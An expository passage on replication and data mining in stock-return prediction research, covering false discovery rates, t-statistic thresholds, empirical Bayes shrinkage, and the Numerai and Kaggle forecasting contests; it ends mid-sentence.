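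Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts found in 2018 that returns were also much weaker in the years before the original samples. This is harder to explain by competition, because there was no paper to read yet. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann, in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the decline at about half and attribute it to different market conditions, since most of these years were before 1963. If selection bias were the cause, returns should drop equally before and after the samples. The drop just after the samples was smaller, which is evidence against selection bias, though weak given that drop's margin of error.

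If a predictor's return were a fair reward for risk, publication shouldn't reduce it, because investors would still dislike the risk after reading about it. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, read the explanations in the papers behind 199 predictors. Those papers attributed 18 per cent of the predictors to risk and 59 per cent to mispricing, and left the cause of the rest uncertain. The predictors attributed to risk did worse than the others after the original samples ended.

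### What a false discovery rate is

Researchers also disagree about how much of this literature was false to begin with, largely because they define "false" differently. Suppose they test 100 predictors, of which 20 are real, using a 5 per cent test, which requires a t-statistic of about 2. If the test has 80 per cent power, it detects 80 per cent of the real predictors, so 16 pass. A worthless predictor passes 5 per cent of the time, so 4 of the 80 worthless ones pass too. The false discovery rate is the share of findings that are false, which here is 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent.

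A worthless predictor passes a t-statistic threshold of 3 only 0.27 per cent of the time. A real predictor with 80 per cent power at the lower threshold has an average t-statistic of 2.8, so about 42 per cent of real predictors still pass the higher one.

| Real predictors among the 100 | Threshold | Real ones that pass | Worthless ones that pass | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
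| 20 | 3 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 54% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 11% |

Findings that pass the higher threshold are much more likely to be real, but that threshold also discards almost half of the real predictors that passed the lower one. With 20 real predictors, an average of 11.4 findings pass only the lower threshold, and 7.6 of those are real. The false discovery rate also depends heavily on how many of the tested ideas were real, which nobody can observe because researchers seldom publish failed tests.

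### The case for a threshold of 3

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, collected 316 factors from 313 papers. They use "factor" for anything researchers have proposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others. They took the published t-statistics as given and asked how large a t-statistic should have to be to count as significant after so many tests.

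The Bonferroni correction is the strictest method. It divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5 per cent. With 316 tests, it requires a t-statistic of 3.78. Other methods only limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. Harvey and colleagues used one that requires a t-statistic of 3.39 to keep this rate at 1 per cent and 2.78 to keep it at 5 per cent. They then estimated that 71 per cent of all the factors researchers had tried were never published, which raised the threshold for a 5 per cent rate to 3.18. They therefore concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.

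They think a factor that comes from economic theory deserves a lower t-statistic threshold than one found by searching data, though still above 2. They also think McLean and Pontiff understate the decay. When McLean and Pontiff rebuilt the 97 predictors, 12 had weak returns even in the original samples, and the 26 per cent decline does not include the drop from the published results to the rebuilt ones. This is a fair point, although some of the 12 were weak only because the original data were no longer available or the original study had used a different method.

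The rule attracted less controversy than the claim that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". Harvey and colleagues support the claim by applying the stricter tests to 296 significant published factors, of which 158 (53 per cent) fail the Bonferroni correction and 80 (27 per cent) fail the test for a 5 per cent false discovery rate.

Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, objects that this confuses failing a strict significance test with being false, and the example above shows that the two can be very different. Harvey and colleagues also fitted a model of all the factors researchers had tried, including unpublished ones. When Chen simulated that model, only about 9 per cent of the factors with a t-statistic above 2 were false.

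Chen is right about the definition, but the 9 per cent figure depends on a guess about the unpublished tests. It comes from a version of the model in which half of the barely significant results are missing. In another version, two thirds are missing, and researchers have tried 2,696 factors, 72 per cent of them worthless. About 97 worthless factors and 314 of the 750 real ones would then pass a threshold of 1.96, for a false discovery rate of about 24 per cent. That is more than twice Chen's figure, but well below one half, so it does not support "most".

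The same uncertainty affects the threshold. To keep the false discovery rate at 5 per cent, the first version needs a t-statistic of 2.27 and the second 2.76. Chen later reported a standard error of about 1 on such thresholds in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to Be Raised?*, so we can't tell from the published t-statistics whether the right threshold is 2 or 3. The threshold of 3 is better understood as a cautious choice, because Harvey and colleagues aimed for a false discovery rate of 1 per cent, while 5 per cent is common in fields such as genomics.

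### Tiny stocks and other definitions of failure

In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 anomalies (predictors that rank stocks) and found that 65 per cent had a t-statistic below 1.96. Among measures of trading frictions, such as how easily a stock trades, 96 per cent did. In their 2017 draft, they called the literature "infested with widespread p-hacking", meaning that researchers had tried variations until something looked significant.

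Most original studies weighted all stocks equally, which gave microcaps, the smallest companies, a large effect on the results. Microcaps make up about 61 per cent of US stocks by number but only 3 per cent by value. Hou and colleagues instead weighted stocks by value, and set the cut-offs for their groups using only stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, where companies are larger. When they used equal weights and cut-offs from all exchanges, the failure rate dropped to 43 per cent.

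Decay after publication doesn't explain the failures, because the failure rate was about the same in the original studies' sample years. A more important reason is what the replication study counted as an anomaly. According to Chen and Zimmermann, the original papers had clearly shown statistical significance for only about 26 per cent of these strategies. Many of the "failures" therefore agree with the original papers, which had never claimed that a long-short portfolio would earn a significant return.

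Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 207 published predictors with the original methods, and 88 per cent had a t-statistic above 2. This shows that the researchers reported their results honestly and that others can reproduce them, but not that anyone could have earned the returns. In the same data, weighting stocks by market value reduces the average return by about 35 per cent, and rebalancing once a year reduces it by about 25 per cent.

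Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, estimated the alphas of 153 factors jointly with a Bayesian model, which uses the results of all the factors to judge each one. If many similar factors have earned money, a positive result for one more is less likely to be luck. In the usual approach to multiple testing, by contrast, each additional test makes the other results more suspect. The joint approach is justified if the factors resemble each other, and Jensen and colleagues sort them into 13 themes.

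They find that most factors replicate, and Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* puts the share at 82 per cent. The returns are before trading costs, which LeCompte's *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability* notes about an earlier draft. Kelly's employer, AQR, trades on factors like these.

Jensen and colleagues also find that factors work in data from 93 countries. This is good evidence against pure luck, because most of the original researchers searched only US data. But Chen and Zimmermann report that returns outside the US are about half as large, so a factor can work abroad and still earn much less than the original paper suggested.

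The table shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition.

| Who counted | What they tested | What counts as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zimmermann | 207 published predictors, original methods | t-statistic below 2 | 12% |
| Chen and Zimmermann | The same | t-statistic below 3 | 42% |
| Jensen and colleagues | 153 factors, estimated jointly | Alpha not reliably above zero | 18% |
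| Harvey and colleagues | 296 significant published factors | Fails a test for a 5% false discovery rate | 27% |
| Harvey and colleagues | The same | Fails the Bonferroni correction | 53% |
| Hou and colleagues | 452 anomalies, equal weights | t-statistic below 1.96 | 43% |
| Hou and colleagues | The same, weighted by value | t-statistic below 1.96 | 65% |
| Hou and colleagues | The same, weighted by value | t-statistic below 2.78 | 82% |

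Changing only the significance threshold and the weighting of stocks moves the failure rate from 43 to 82 per cent for the same 452 anomalies. Most of these results are compatible. Researchers found real patterns in past returns, but many are weak, and the strongest are often in stocks that make up little of the market's value.

### How much of a published return is luck

Chen and Zimmermann estimate the selection bias from the published t-statistics themselves. They treat each t-statistic as a true value plus noise with a variance of 1, and assume that the true values of researchers' ideas vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best estimate of the true value is then

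$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right)t$$

This is the same kind of shrinkage as in ridge regression. If no idea had any value, $\sigma$ would be zero and the published t-statistics would bunch just above 2, the point at which a result becomes publishable. But 58 per cent of the 207 are above 3, and 12 are above 8. A $\sigma$ of about 3 fits the data best. The formula therefore removes a tenth of each t-statistic, so a published 3 becomes 2.7. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that the models of Harvey and colleagues and of Jensen and colleagues each imply a correction of about 13 per cent.

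Luck alone can't explain t-statistics this large. A researcher would need to test about 16,000 worthless predictors to get one with a t-statistic above 4, and 74 of the 207 have t-statistics above 4. But a large t-statistic doesn't rule out a flaw in the data, such as the bouncing prices that Nikolopoulos simulated. Small stocks have the widest gaps between buyers' and sellers' quotes, so the equal-weighted returns in many original studies may include some profit that nobody could have collected.

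Chen's argument that most findings are true is simpler. If every strategy that researchers tried were worthless, 5 per cent would still have a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value. The false share of findings that pass this threshold is therefore at most 5 per cent divided by the share of all tried strategies that pass. Chen estimates the share that pass from about 29,000 strategies that a computer built mechanically from company accounts, assuming that researchers do at least as well as this search. When the stocks in each strategy are weighted equally, 33 per cent pass, so at most 15 per cent of the findings are false. A refinement lowers this bound to 9 per cent.

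With value weights, only 10.7 per cent of the strategies have a t-statistic above 2, which raises the same bound to 47 per cent, or 41 per cent with the refinement. Adjusting the returns for market exposure lowers the refined figure to 22 per cent. These are upper limits, so the true rates could be much lower, but the reassuring figures of 9 and 15 per cent apply only to equal-weighted portfolios.

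If selection bias is only 10 to 15 per cent, most of the decay must be a real fall in returns. Chen and Zimmermann find support for this in the timing of the decay. The average return is about 25 per cent lower three years after the original sample ends and 50 per cent lower after ten. Because their chart uses three-year averages, even a sudden drop would appear as a gradual fall over three years. But luck in the original sample can't explain the further fall between the third year and the tenth, because its effect on the averages would have disappeared by the third year.

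### What investors could have earned

The average predictor still earned 0.26 per cent a month after publication in McLean and Pontiff's data. *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* (Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden, 2025) argues that much of this return was never available to investors. An investor who reads about a new predictor must decide how much to invest in it alongside the market using only returns from before publication.

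Suppose the market earns 8 per cent a year over Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent. A new predictor's long-short portfolio also earned 8 per cent a year before publication, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and no correlation with the market. The mix with the highest Sharpe ratio holds each in proportion to its average return divided by its variance, so it puts $2.56 in the predictor's portfolio for every dollar in the market.

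If the predictor's return then falls to 2 per cent, this mix has a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, so the investor would have done better with the market alone. An investor who knew about the fall in advance would have put in 64 cents for every dollar and reached a ratio of 0.54. The usual alpha regression assumes this foresight, because it uses returns from after publication to choose the mix.

Gonçalves and colleagues measured both kinds of alpha for 177 anomalies, using data through 2023. The usual alpha was smaller after publication but still clearly positive (t-statistic 9.4). The average alpha for an investor who chose the mix using only pre-publication data was close to zero (t-statistic 0.38).

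A 58 per cent fall in return would not have caused this in the example, since the mix would still have a ratio of 0.55. The damage probably comes from how much the decline varies across predictors, because an investor loses a lot on those that stop working altogether. This would also explain why the result hardly changed when Gonçalves and colleagues allowed for the typical decay when choosing the mix.

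Shrinkage helped only if the investor assumed from the start that most anomalies had very small alphas. Investors who used previously published anomalies to estimate how much to shrink would have bet too much and still earned an average alpha close to zero, probably because this kind of shrinkage corrects for luck in the sample but not for the competition that follows.

Investors who combined many anomalies and shrank the estimates could still have earned positive alphas after publication, before trading costs. Gonçalves and colleagues calculate that such investors would trade too cautiously to eliminate the alphas, which may be why some predictability survives. Chen cites his work with Mihail Velikov, which found that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after subtracting the gap between buying and selling prices.

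## Searching 136,000 strategies on purpose and shrinking the results

Much of the disagreement over published predictors arises because the number of ideas that researchers tried and dropped is unknown. Running the whole search on a computer and keeping every result avoids this problem. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, did this with 136,192 long-short strategies, generated without any theory of why they should make money. They borrowed the approach from biology and chemistry, where laboratories automatically screen huge numbers of samples and follow up on those with extreme results.

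They built the strategies from three kinds of raw material:

- Company accounts: divide one accounting item by another, or divide the change in one item by the earlier level of another. This gives 29,314 features.
- Past returns: choose four of the past 20 quarters and compute the average, variance, skewness or kurtosis of a stock's returns in them. With a few simpler measures, this gives 19,402 features.
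- Ticker symbols, the letters that identify a stock on an exchange: sort stocks into 20 groups by the first letter, buy two of the groups and sell two others short, then do the same with the second, third and fourth letters. This gives 19,380 portfolios.

Each one comes in an equal-weighted and a value-weighted version, which makes six families of strategies.

### Empirical Bayes

Write a strategy's t-statistic as

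$$t = \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the value it would have without luck and $\varepsilon$ is luck. The variance of $\varepsilon$ is 1, because the t-statistic measures returns in units of their standard error. If luck is unrelated to the true values, the variance of the t-statistics across a family of strategies is

$$\text{Var}(t) = \text{Var}(\mu) + 1$$

Nobody can observe $\mu$ for a single strategy, but anyone with thousands of strategies can compute Var(t). In a family of pure noise every $\mu$ is zero, so the variance is 1. Any excess over 1 measures how much the strategies truly differ. If the variance is 4, then 3 of the 4 units are signal, and the best guess is that three quarters of any given t-statistic is real. In general, the best linear estimate of $\mu$ is the slope from regressing $\mu$ on $t$, which is Var(μ)/Var(t), multiplied by $t$:

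$$\hat\mu = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\text{Var}(t)}\right)t$$

| Variance of the family's t-statistics | Share of each t-statistic to keep | What a t-statistic of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.7 |

Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes. It is Bayesian because it combines each result with a prior belief about strategies of that kind, and empirical because the prior comes from the data. Chen and Zimmermann used the same formula on published t-statistics, but they had to guess what the unpublished ones looked like.

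The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of strategies searched. If some strategies are real, a search ten times larger turns up ten times as many lucky ones with a t-statistic near 3 and ten times as many real ones, so the average true value of strategies with that t-statistic stays the same. If all of them are worthless, the best of 10,000 tends to look better than the best of 100, but the formula shrinks every result to zero, however large the search. A larger search helps a little, because it estimates the variance more precisely.

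The amount of shrinkage depends on which strategies are grouped into one family. If half of a collection had t-statistics with a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 4, pooling them would give a variance of 2.5. The formula would then keep 60 per cent of every t-statistic, including those in the first half, where the strategies are worthless. Chen and Dim therefore estimate the shrinkage separately for each of the six families. They also allow a family to contain two groups, such as many weak strategies and a few strong ones, in which case the amount of shrinkage varies with the t-statistic.

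### Stock tickers as a placebo

No sensible theory connects the second letter of a ticker symbol with the stock's return. Campbell Harvey proposed sorting stocks by ticker letters in a 2017 address, as an example of mindless data mining. The ticker strategies use the same stocks and months as the others, and there are about as many of them. They therefore serve as a placebo, and if the method found signal in them, something would be wrong with the method.

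It found none. The t-statistics of both ticker families closely follow the standard normal distribution, so the estimated returns are almost exactly zero. The table shows the results for the six families. The third column gives the range of average returns for the middle 90 per cent of each family, and the last shows which families produced the top 1 per cent of strategies when Chen and Dim ranked them all by estimated Sharpe ratio.

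| Family | Strategies | Average return per year, 5th to 95th percentile | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, equal weights | 29,314 | −7.0% to 3.7% | 91.0% |
| Accounting, value weights | 29,314 | −4.5% to 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Past returns, equal weights | 19,402 | −5.3% to 2.1% | 8.6% |
| Past returns, value weights | 19,402 | −3.4% to 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Tickers, equal weights | 19,380 | −0.9% to 0.8% | 0.0% |
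| Tickers, value weights | 19,380 | −2.2% to 1.6% | 0.0% |

A large negative return is as useful as a large positive one, since an investor can swap the long and short sides. But a wide range of returns across strategies is not enough to show real signal. Value-weighted past-return strategies also have a wide range, but their returns are noisier, and their t-statistics are close to those of pure noise.

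The placebo can miss false profits caused by the bouncing prices of tiny stocks. Sorting by ticker spreads these stocks evenly over both sides of the portfolio, so any such profits cancel out. They may not cancel when the sorting uses accounting ratios or past returns.

Shared luck can also make the formula keep too much of each result. Suppose that all the strategies in a family are worthless, but a quarter of each one's variance comes from a common movement that half of them bet on and half bet against. If that movement happened to have a t-statistic of 2 over the period, the variance of t-statistics across strategies would be about 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 = 1.75. The formula would then keep 43 per cent of every result when it should keep nothing. Accounting strategies share common movements, and ticker strategies probably share fewer. The estimates therefore need to be tested on later returns,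 because shared luck would not continue.

### Whether the predictions held up

Each year from 1983, Chen and Dim estimated the model on the previous 20 years of returns. They sorted the strategies in each family into 20 groups by past return, predicted each group's return, and recorded its actual return over the next year. Six families with 20 groups each make 120 tests.

From 1983 to 2004, almost all of the 120 predictions were within two standard errors of the actual return. The most extreme ticker groups earned up to 4 per cent a year in-sample, and the method correctly predicted that they would earn about zero afterwards. For value-weighted accounting strategies, it shrank extremes of −8 and +9 per cent to about −3 and +2. The lowest group of equal-weighted accounting strategies returned −11 per cent in-sample and −8 per cent afterwards, almost exactly as predicted. The tests are not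 independent, because the groups hold overlapping stocks, and 40 of the tests are of ticker groups with a predicted return of zero. But the accounting results are hard to explain by luck shared across the groups.

After 2004 the predictions were much worse. Equal-weighted accounting strategies were the only family with sizeable predicted returns, as extreme as −9 per cent a year, but their actual returns were much closer to zero. Past-return strategies stopped working altogether. The method learns from a 20-year window, so for most of this period its data still included years when many investors had to order company accounts by post.

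The table compares portfolios of the best mined strategies with the average of published ones, from 1983 to 2020 and before trading costs.

| Portfolio | Average number of strategies | Return per year | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, ranked by empirical Bayes | 1,278 | 5.70% | 1.46 |
| Top 1%, ranked by raw past Sharpe ratio | 1,278 | 5.72% | 1.45 |
| Top 10%, ranked by empirical Bayes | 12,777 | 2.77% | 1.16 |
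| All published predictors | 203 | 5.88% | 2.03 |
| Predictors published before 2004 | 82 | 5.23% | 1.55 |

The mined portfolio nearly matched the published predictors' return, even though researchers had chosen those predictors partly by looking at returns in these same years. The published predictors had a higher Sharpe ratio, probably because they were more varied. Most of the top mined strategies in 1993, for example, were variations on shorting companies with a lot of debt or fast-growing interest payments.

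Ranking strategies by their raw past Sharpe ratio did just as well as empirical Bayes. Within a family, the simple shrinkage formula multiplies every t-statistic by the same number, so their order doesn't change, and nearly all the strategies that pass a strict cut-off come from the same family. Shrinkage is therefore less useful for choosing strategies than for deciding how much money to put in them.

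The returns also faded, with the top 1 per cent of strategies earning 8.17 per cent a year up to 2005 and 2.03 per cent after. Chen and Dim think better information technology is the main reason, since returns also fell on thousands of strategies that never appeared in a journal. But these strategies share themes with published ones, so investors who traded on published predictors may have reduced their returns as well.

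### Strict thresholds on the same data

The 136,192 strategies also make it possible to check the multiple-testing rules against later returns. These rules look for the lowest threshold $h$ at which

$$\frac{\text{chance that a worthless strategy exceeds } h}{\text{share of strategies that exceed } h}\times c \;\le\; q$$

The fraction estimates the false discovery rate, and $q$ is the highest rate the researcher will accept. The rules differ in the constant $c$. Harvey and colleagues' preferred rule sets $c$ to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is about 10.9 for 29,314 strategies, and sets $q$ to 1 per cent. John Storey's 2002 rule estimates $c$ as the share of strategies that are worthless, which is at most 1, and Chen and Dim use it with $q$ at 10 per cent. The first rule is therefore at least about 109 times as strict.

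Five of the 120 groups earned at least 3 per cent a year out of sample between 1983 and 2020. Harvey and colleagues' rule accepted one of the five, and Storey's accepted four. A third rule, which limits the risk of an unusually high share of false discoveries, accepted three. Five groups are a small sample, and a strict rule still makes sense for someone who would lose a lot by trading a worthless strategy.

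### Mined ratios against published predictors

Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann had already compared data-mined predictors with published ones in the study that sorted published predictors into risk and mispricing. For each published predictor, they searched the accounting ratios for those with a t-statistic above 2 in the years the original paper covered. About 6,000 passed each time, and their average was the benchmark.

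After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their return and the mined ratios kept 51 per cent. Mined ratios with a t-statistic above just 0.5 did only moderately worse than the published predictors. Ticker portfolios with a t-statistic above 2 earned about zero afterwards. This fits empirical Bayes, which predicts that the quality of the strategies searched matters much more than the strictness of the t-statistic cutoff.

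Mining also found themes before economists wrote about them. Chen and colleagues ranked accounting items by how well ratios built on them had predicted returns from 1963 to 1980, when journals had published only a handful of predictors. All of the top 20 items belonged to themes that later appeared in economists' work. The table shows one strategy for each theme. All four strategies sell short the companies where the item grew fastest, and they weight stocks equally.

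| Change in | Theme | Papers cited for the theme | Return per month, 1963–1980 | Share of that return kept, 1981–2004 | Share kept after 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | Investment | 2004, 2008 | 0.86% | 105% | 32% |
| Common stock | Raising money from investors | 1999, 2008 | 0.81% | 66% | 34% |
| Inventories | Accruals and inventory growth | 1996, 2002, 2012 | 0.66% | 122% | 22% |
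| Cost of goods sold | Earnings surprises | 1984, 1996 | 0.60% | 87% | 23% |

Across all 20 items, returns did not shrink on average between 1981 and 2004. Asset growth earned its full return for 24 years after a computer could have found it, mostly before economists described it. After 2004 it earned about a third as much.

As a group, the most famous predictors did no better than mined ones. Stocks with high book value relative to their market price beat the others by 0.96 per cent a month from 1963 to 1990, and by 0.62 per cent from 1991 to 2021. The monthly return from 171 mined ratios with similar early results fell from 0.83 to 0.69 per cent. Momentum held up better than its 44 mined counterparts, earning 0.66 per cent a month after its original sample against their 0.48.

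### Whether theory helps to pick predictors that last

Many economists believe that a good theory protects against overfitting. John Cochrane writes in his textbook *Asset Pricing* that the best hope for finding robust factors is to understand the economic risks behind them. According to Chen and colleagues, theory helps if, among predictors with the same past result, it picks out those with higher or more stable true returns. Returns earned for bearing risk should be more stable than returns from mispricing.

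Predictors that the original papers explained by risk tended to lose more of their return after the sample ended than other predictors did. Predictors in general lost 43 per cent, and the risk-based ones lost a further 23 percentage points, although this extra loss is only marginally significant. Predictors supported by more mathematical theory did not keep more of their return either. One paper argued that companies with a lot of real estate are riskier and therefore earn higher returns, and supported this with a model of the whole economy that matched US data. The strategy earned 0.01 per cent a month between 2005, when the paper's sample ended, and 2022.

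Chen and colleagues state the result more mildly in the newest version of the study, reporting that risk-based predictors do about as well as mined ones. Predictors published without a firm explanation do slightly better. Many of these use past returns, which the mined accounting ratios don't cover.

I would not conclude from this that theory is useless.

The sample has only 34 risk-based predictors, and a typical long-short return has a monthly standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A five-year average monthly return therefore has a standard error of 0.45 points, more than half the size of a typical published return. The test also can't distinguish a theory that led a researcher to a predictor from one written after seeing the returns. Chen and colleagues suggest that a talented theorist can justify almost any pattern, and a theory written to fit the returns would offer no protection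 against overfitting.

Chen and Dim think theory can help where data mining fails. No one could have learned from returns before 2004 that cheap online access to company accounts would make old patterns unreliable, but someone who thought about why those patterns existed might have expected it.

### Hindsight, small stocks and costs

The search involved some hindsight. Chen and colleagues took their accounting items from an earlier study, which kept only items with at least 20 years of data and an average of at least 1,000 companies a year. Investors in 1963 could not have known which items would qualify, and no one in 1983 could have run 136,192 backtests. The decision to search accounting data is a smaller concern, because Chen and Dim also gave the method tickers and past returns, and it picked out the accounting strategies using only earlier data.

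Small stocks are a bigger problem. Each June, Chen and colleagues sorted the mined ratios into five groups by their returns over the past 30 years. With equal weights, which count small stocks as much as large ones, the lowest group had lost 0.59 per cent a month over those 30 years and lost 0.49 per cent a month over the following year, so an investor who reversed the bet would have kept most of the return. With value weights, the monthly loss shrank from 0.38 to 0.16 per cent. After 2004, the value-weighted loss shrank from 0.37 to 0.05 per cent.

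Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, applied empirical Bayes to about 200 published predictors under conditions closer to those a large fund faces. They kept only stocks among the 3,000 largest and in the top 90 per cent of the market by value. The median predictor earned 0.48 per cent a month across all stocks up to 2005, but 0.07 per cent among the larger stocks from 2006 on. In this later sample the variance of the t-statistics was 1.09, so the shrinkage formula keeps only 8 per cent of each return, and the best predictor's return falls from 0.66 per cent a month to 0.06.

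That last figure is probably a little too low. The formula shrinks results towards zero, but the median t-statistic was 0.45, so the typical predictor seems to have earned slightly more than nothing. Shrinking towards the median return instead would give the best predictor about 0.12 per cent a month. The variance is also uncertain. With 200 independent t-statistics, its standard error is about 0.1, so the true variance could be as high as 1.3, which would raise the estimate to about 0.15 per cent. Chen and Welch estimate that trading a typical predictor across all stocks costs close to 0.20 per cent a month. Larger stocks are cheaper to trade, but even the best of the 200 predictors would have earned little after costs.

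## Prediction contests with anonymised features

Chen and Dim's program kept every strategy it tried, but its designers already knew that company accounts had predicted returns. A contest can withhold most such knowledge by giving entrants a table of features with the names removed, so that they can't look up what economists have written about them and must rely on statistics. Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, runs the best-known contest of this kind and trades on the entrants' combined forecasts.

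### Numerai's data and target

Each row of the data is one stock on one date, and all the rows for a date form an "era". The features range from price-earnings ratios to analyst ratings, and Numerai sorts most of them into five bins, numbered 0 to 4. Numerai's *Data* advises entrants to treat each era as a single observation, for the same reason that Gu and colleagues counted months instead of stock-months.

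Numerai's main target is a stock's return over the next 60 business days, minus the part that market, country, sector and common factors explain. The fund hedges its exposure to these factors anyway, and removing them makes the bets on different stocks more independent, which raises breadth in Grinold's law.

Older versions of Numerai's documentation describe data in which entrants could not follow a stock from one era to the next. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset*, released on 16 October 2026, has 1,040 features and real stock identifiers. The identifiers let entrants add outside data, but they also let someone who remembers which companies boomed tilt a model towards them.

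Even when feature names are hidden, the organiser can still choose features with hindsight. Numerai says it engineered each feature to predict the target or to complement other features. The validation data start in January 2019, so if Numerai judged the 2026 features partly by their performance since then, validation scores are too high. Live rounds avoid this problem because they score forecasts on returns that nobody has seen yet.

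### Scores and stakes

Numerai's basic score is a modified correlation. The code ranks the forecasts, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution, and raises both forecasts and targets to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs. A forecast two standard deviations from the middle then counts 2.8 times as much as one a single standard deviation away. Numerai does this because it wants the score to track portfolio returns, and a long-short portfolio earns most of its money from the extremes.

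A second score measures what a submission adds to the Meta Model, which is the average of the entrants' forecasts weighted by the money each has staked. A copy of the Meta Model may correlate well with returns but contributes nothing new.

Numerai switched to "neutral" versions of both scores for rounds from 6 November 2026. To neutralise a set of forecasts $p$, one regresses them on the exposures to be removed and keeps the residual:

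$$p^* = p - N(N'N)^{-1}N'p$$

Here $N$ has one column per exposure and one row per stock. The result has no linear relation to any of the columns, so a model can no longer score by betting on those exposures.

Entrants can stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on their own models. Numerai's *Staking* gives the return on a stake as

$$\min\left(2,\ \max\left(-1,\ 8\,\text{NCORR} + 32\,\text{NMMC}\right)\right)$$

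where NCORR is the neutral correlation and NMMC the neutral contribution to the Meta Model. A model with scores of 0.01 and 0.005 would earn 24 per cent on its stake over the 60 days. Numerai destroys the tokens that losing models forfeit, and models without a stake have no weight in the Meta Model.

The stakes are there because "any submission can be accidentally right", and people who risk money presumably believe in their models. Staking addresses selection bias differently from deflating a Sharpe ratio. One weakness is that a worthless model scores about zero on average, so staking on it is risky but loses nothing on average. The new limits slightly favour such a model, since a stake can gain 200 per cent but lose only 100. If a worthless model's weighted score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the limits add an average of 0.4 per cent of the stake per round, and with a standard deviation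 of 1 they add about 7 per cent.

Numerai also scheduled a penalty, starting on 14 November, for models whose forecasts change quickly from one submission to the next. Under its formula, a model with a churn score of 0.2 keeps 54 per cent of any gain.

### What a good correlation looks like

Numerai entrants usually regard an average correlation of 0.02 to 0.03 as good, which is an R² of only 0.04 to 0.09 per cent. If Numerai scored 5,000 stocks with independent residual returns, a worthless forecast's correlation would vary around zero from era to era with a standard deviation of 0.014, so a single good round is very weak evidence of skill.

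According to Numerai's *Scoring*, a model's rank depends on its average score over the past year. A year has enough trading days for about 250 rounds, but only about four 60-day periods that don't overlap. At best, the average therefore has a standard error of about 0.007, and a true correlation of 0.02 would have a t-statistic of nearly 3. If a model's correlation varied between periods with a standard deviation of 0.03, the t-statistic would be about 1.3.

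Numerai doesn't let entrants erase a model's history, so they can't hide its bad years. They can still start new models, so the top scores on the model leaderboard are biased upward because they are the best of many. The account leaderboard weights each model by its stake, which makes it harder to benefit from a lucky model that the entrant never staked.

### The fund's record

Numerai's strategy began trading in September 2019. Two years later, when it managed only about $43 million, Numerai reported that it had beaten an index of similar funds by 26 per cent. The fund lost 17 per cent in 2023 and gained 25 per cent in 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge fund Numerai secures $500m JPMorgan allocation* (2025), and was up about 6 per cent partway through 2025.

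Numerai reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.75 for 2024, after fees, but computes it with a risk-free rate of zero. Its return of 25.45 per cent implies a volatility of about 9.3 per cent. Treasury bills paid about 5 per cent that year, and subtracting this from the return, as is standard, lowers the ratio to about 2.2. That year was also the fund's best. An investor who held the fund through both 2023 and 2024 gained about 4 per cent in total, less than half of what Treasury bills paid over the two years.

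By December 2026 the fund managed more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, and planned to close to new investors at $1 billion. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* takes these figures from a company announcement that covers assets and hiring but gives no 2026 return. Growth in assets is weak evidence of skill, especially when JPMorgan alone had committed up to $500 million. The fund's returns also reflect Numerai's own hedging, borrowing and trading, so they don't measure how much the entrants' forecasts contributed.

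### Two contests on Kaggle

Kaggle is Google's website for machine-learning contests. Entrants usually see their scores on a public leaderboard while the contest is open, but the final ranking uses data they haven't been scored on. In market contests, this data often comes from after entries close.

Jane Street, a trading firm, has run two such contests. In the earlier one, entrants received 130 anonymous features and decided whether to take each of a long series of possible trades. Wang, in *Kaggle Jane Street Market Prediction Competition Summary and Model Insights*, describes a score that rewards both profit and stability. With $p_i$ as the profit on day $i$ and $D$ as the number of days, it was

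$$u = \min(\max(t,0),6)\,\sum_i p_i, \qquad t = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}\sqrt{\frac{250}{D}}$$

The quantity $t$ is close to a yearly Sharpe ratio. The organisers capped it at 6, which suggests they expected ratios far above any in the monthly studies. BulletTech (2022) notes that the final rankings were regularly updated with later market data.

In the second contest, which opened in 2024, entrants forecast an anonymous quantity called responder_6. According to course slides from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, entries were scored by R² against a forecast of zero, with a weight on each observation. Leading scores were around 0.01, or 1 per cent of the variance.

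Hull Tactical's contest asked for a daily position in the S&P 500 between zero and twice the investor's capital. sudo-de, in *hull_tactical_market_prediction_using_hyperopt*, describes the score as a Sharpe ratio with penalties for excess volatility and for trailing the market. The scoring code divides the ratio by

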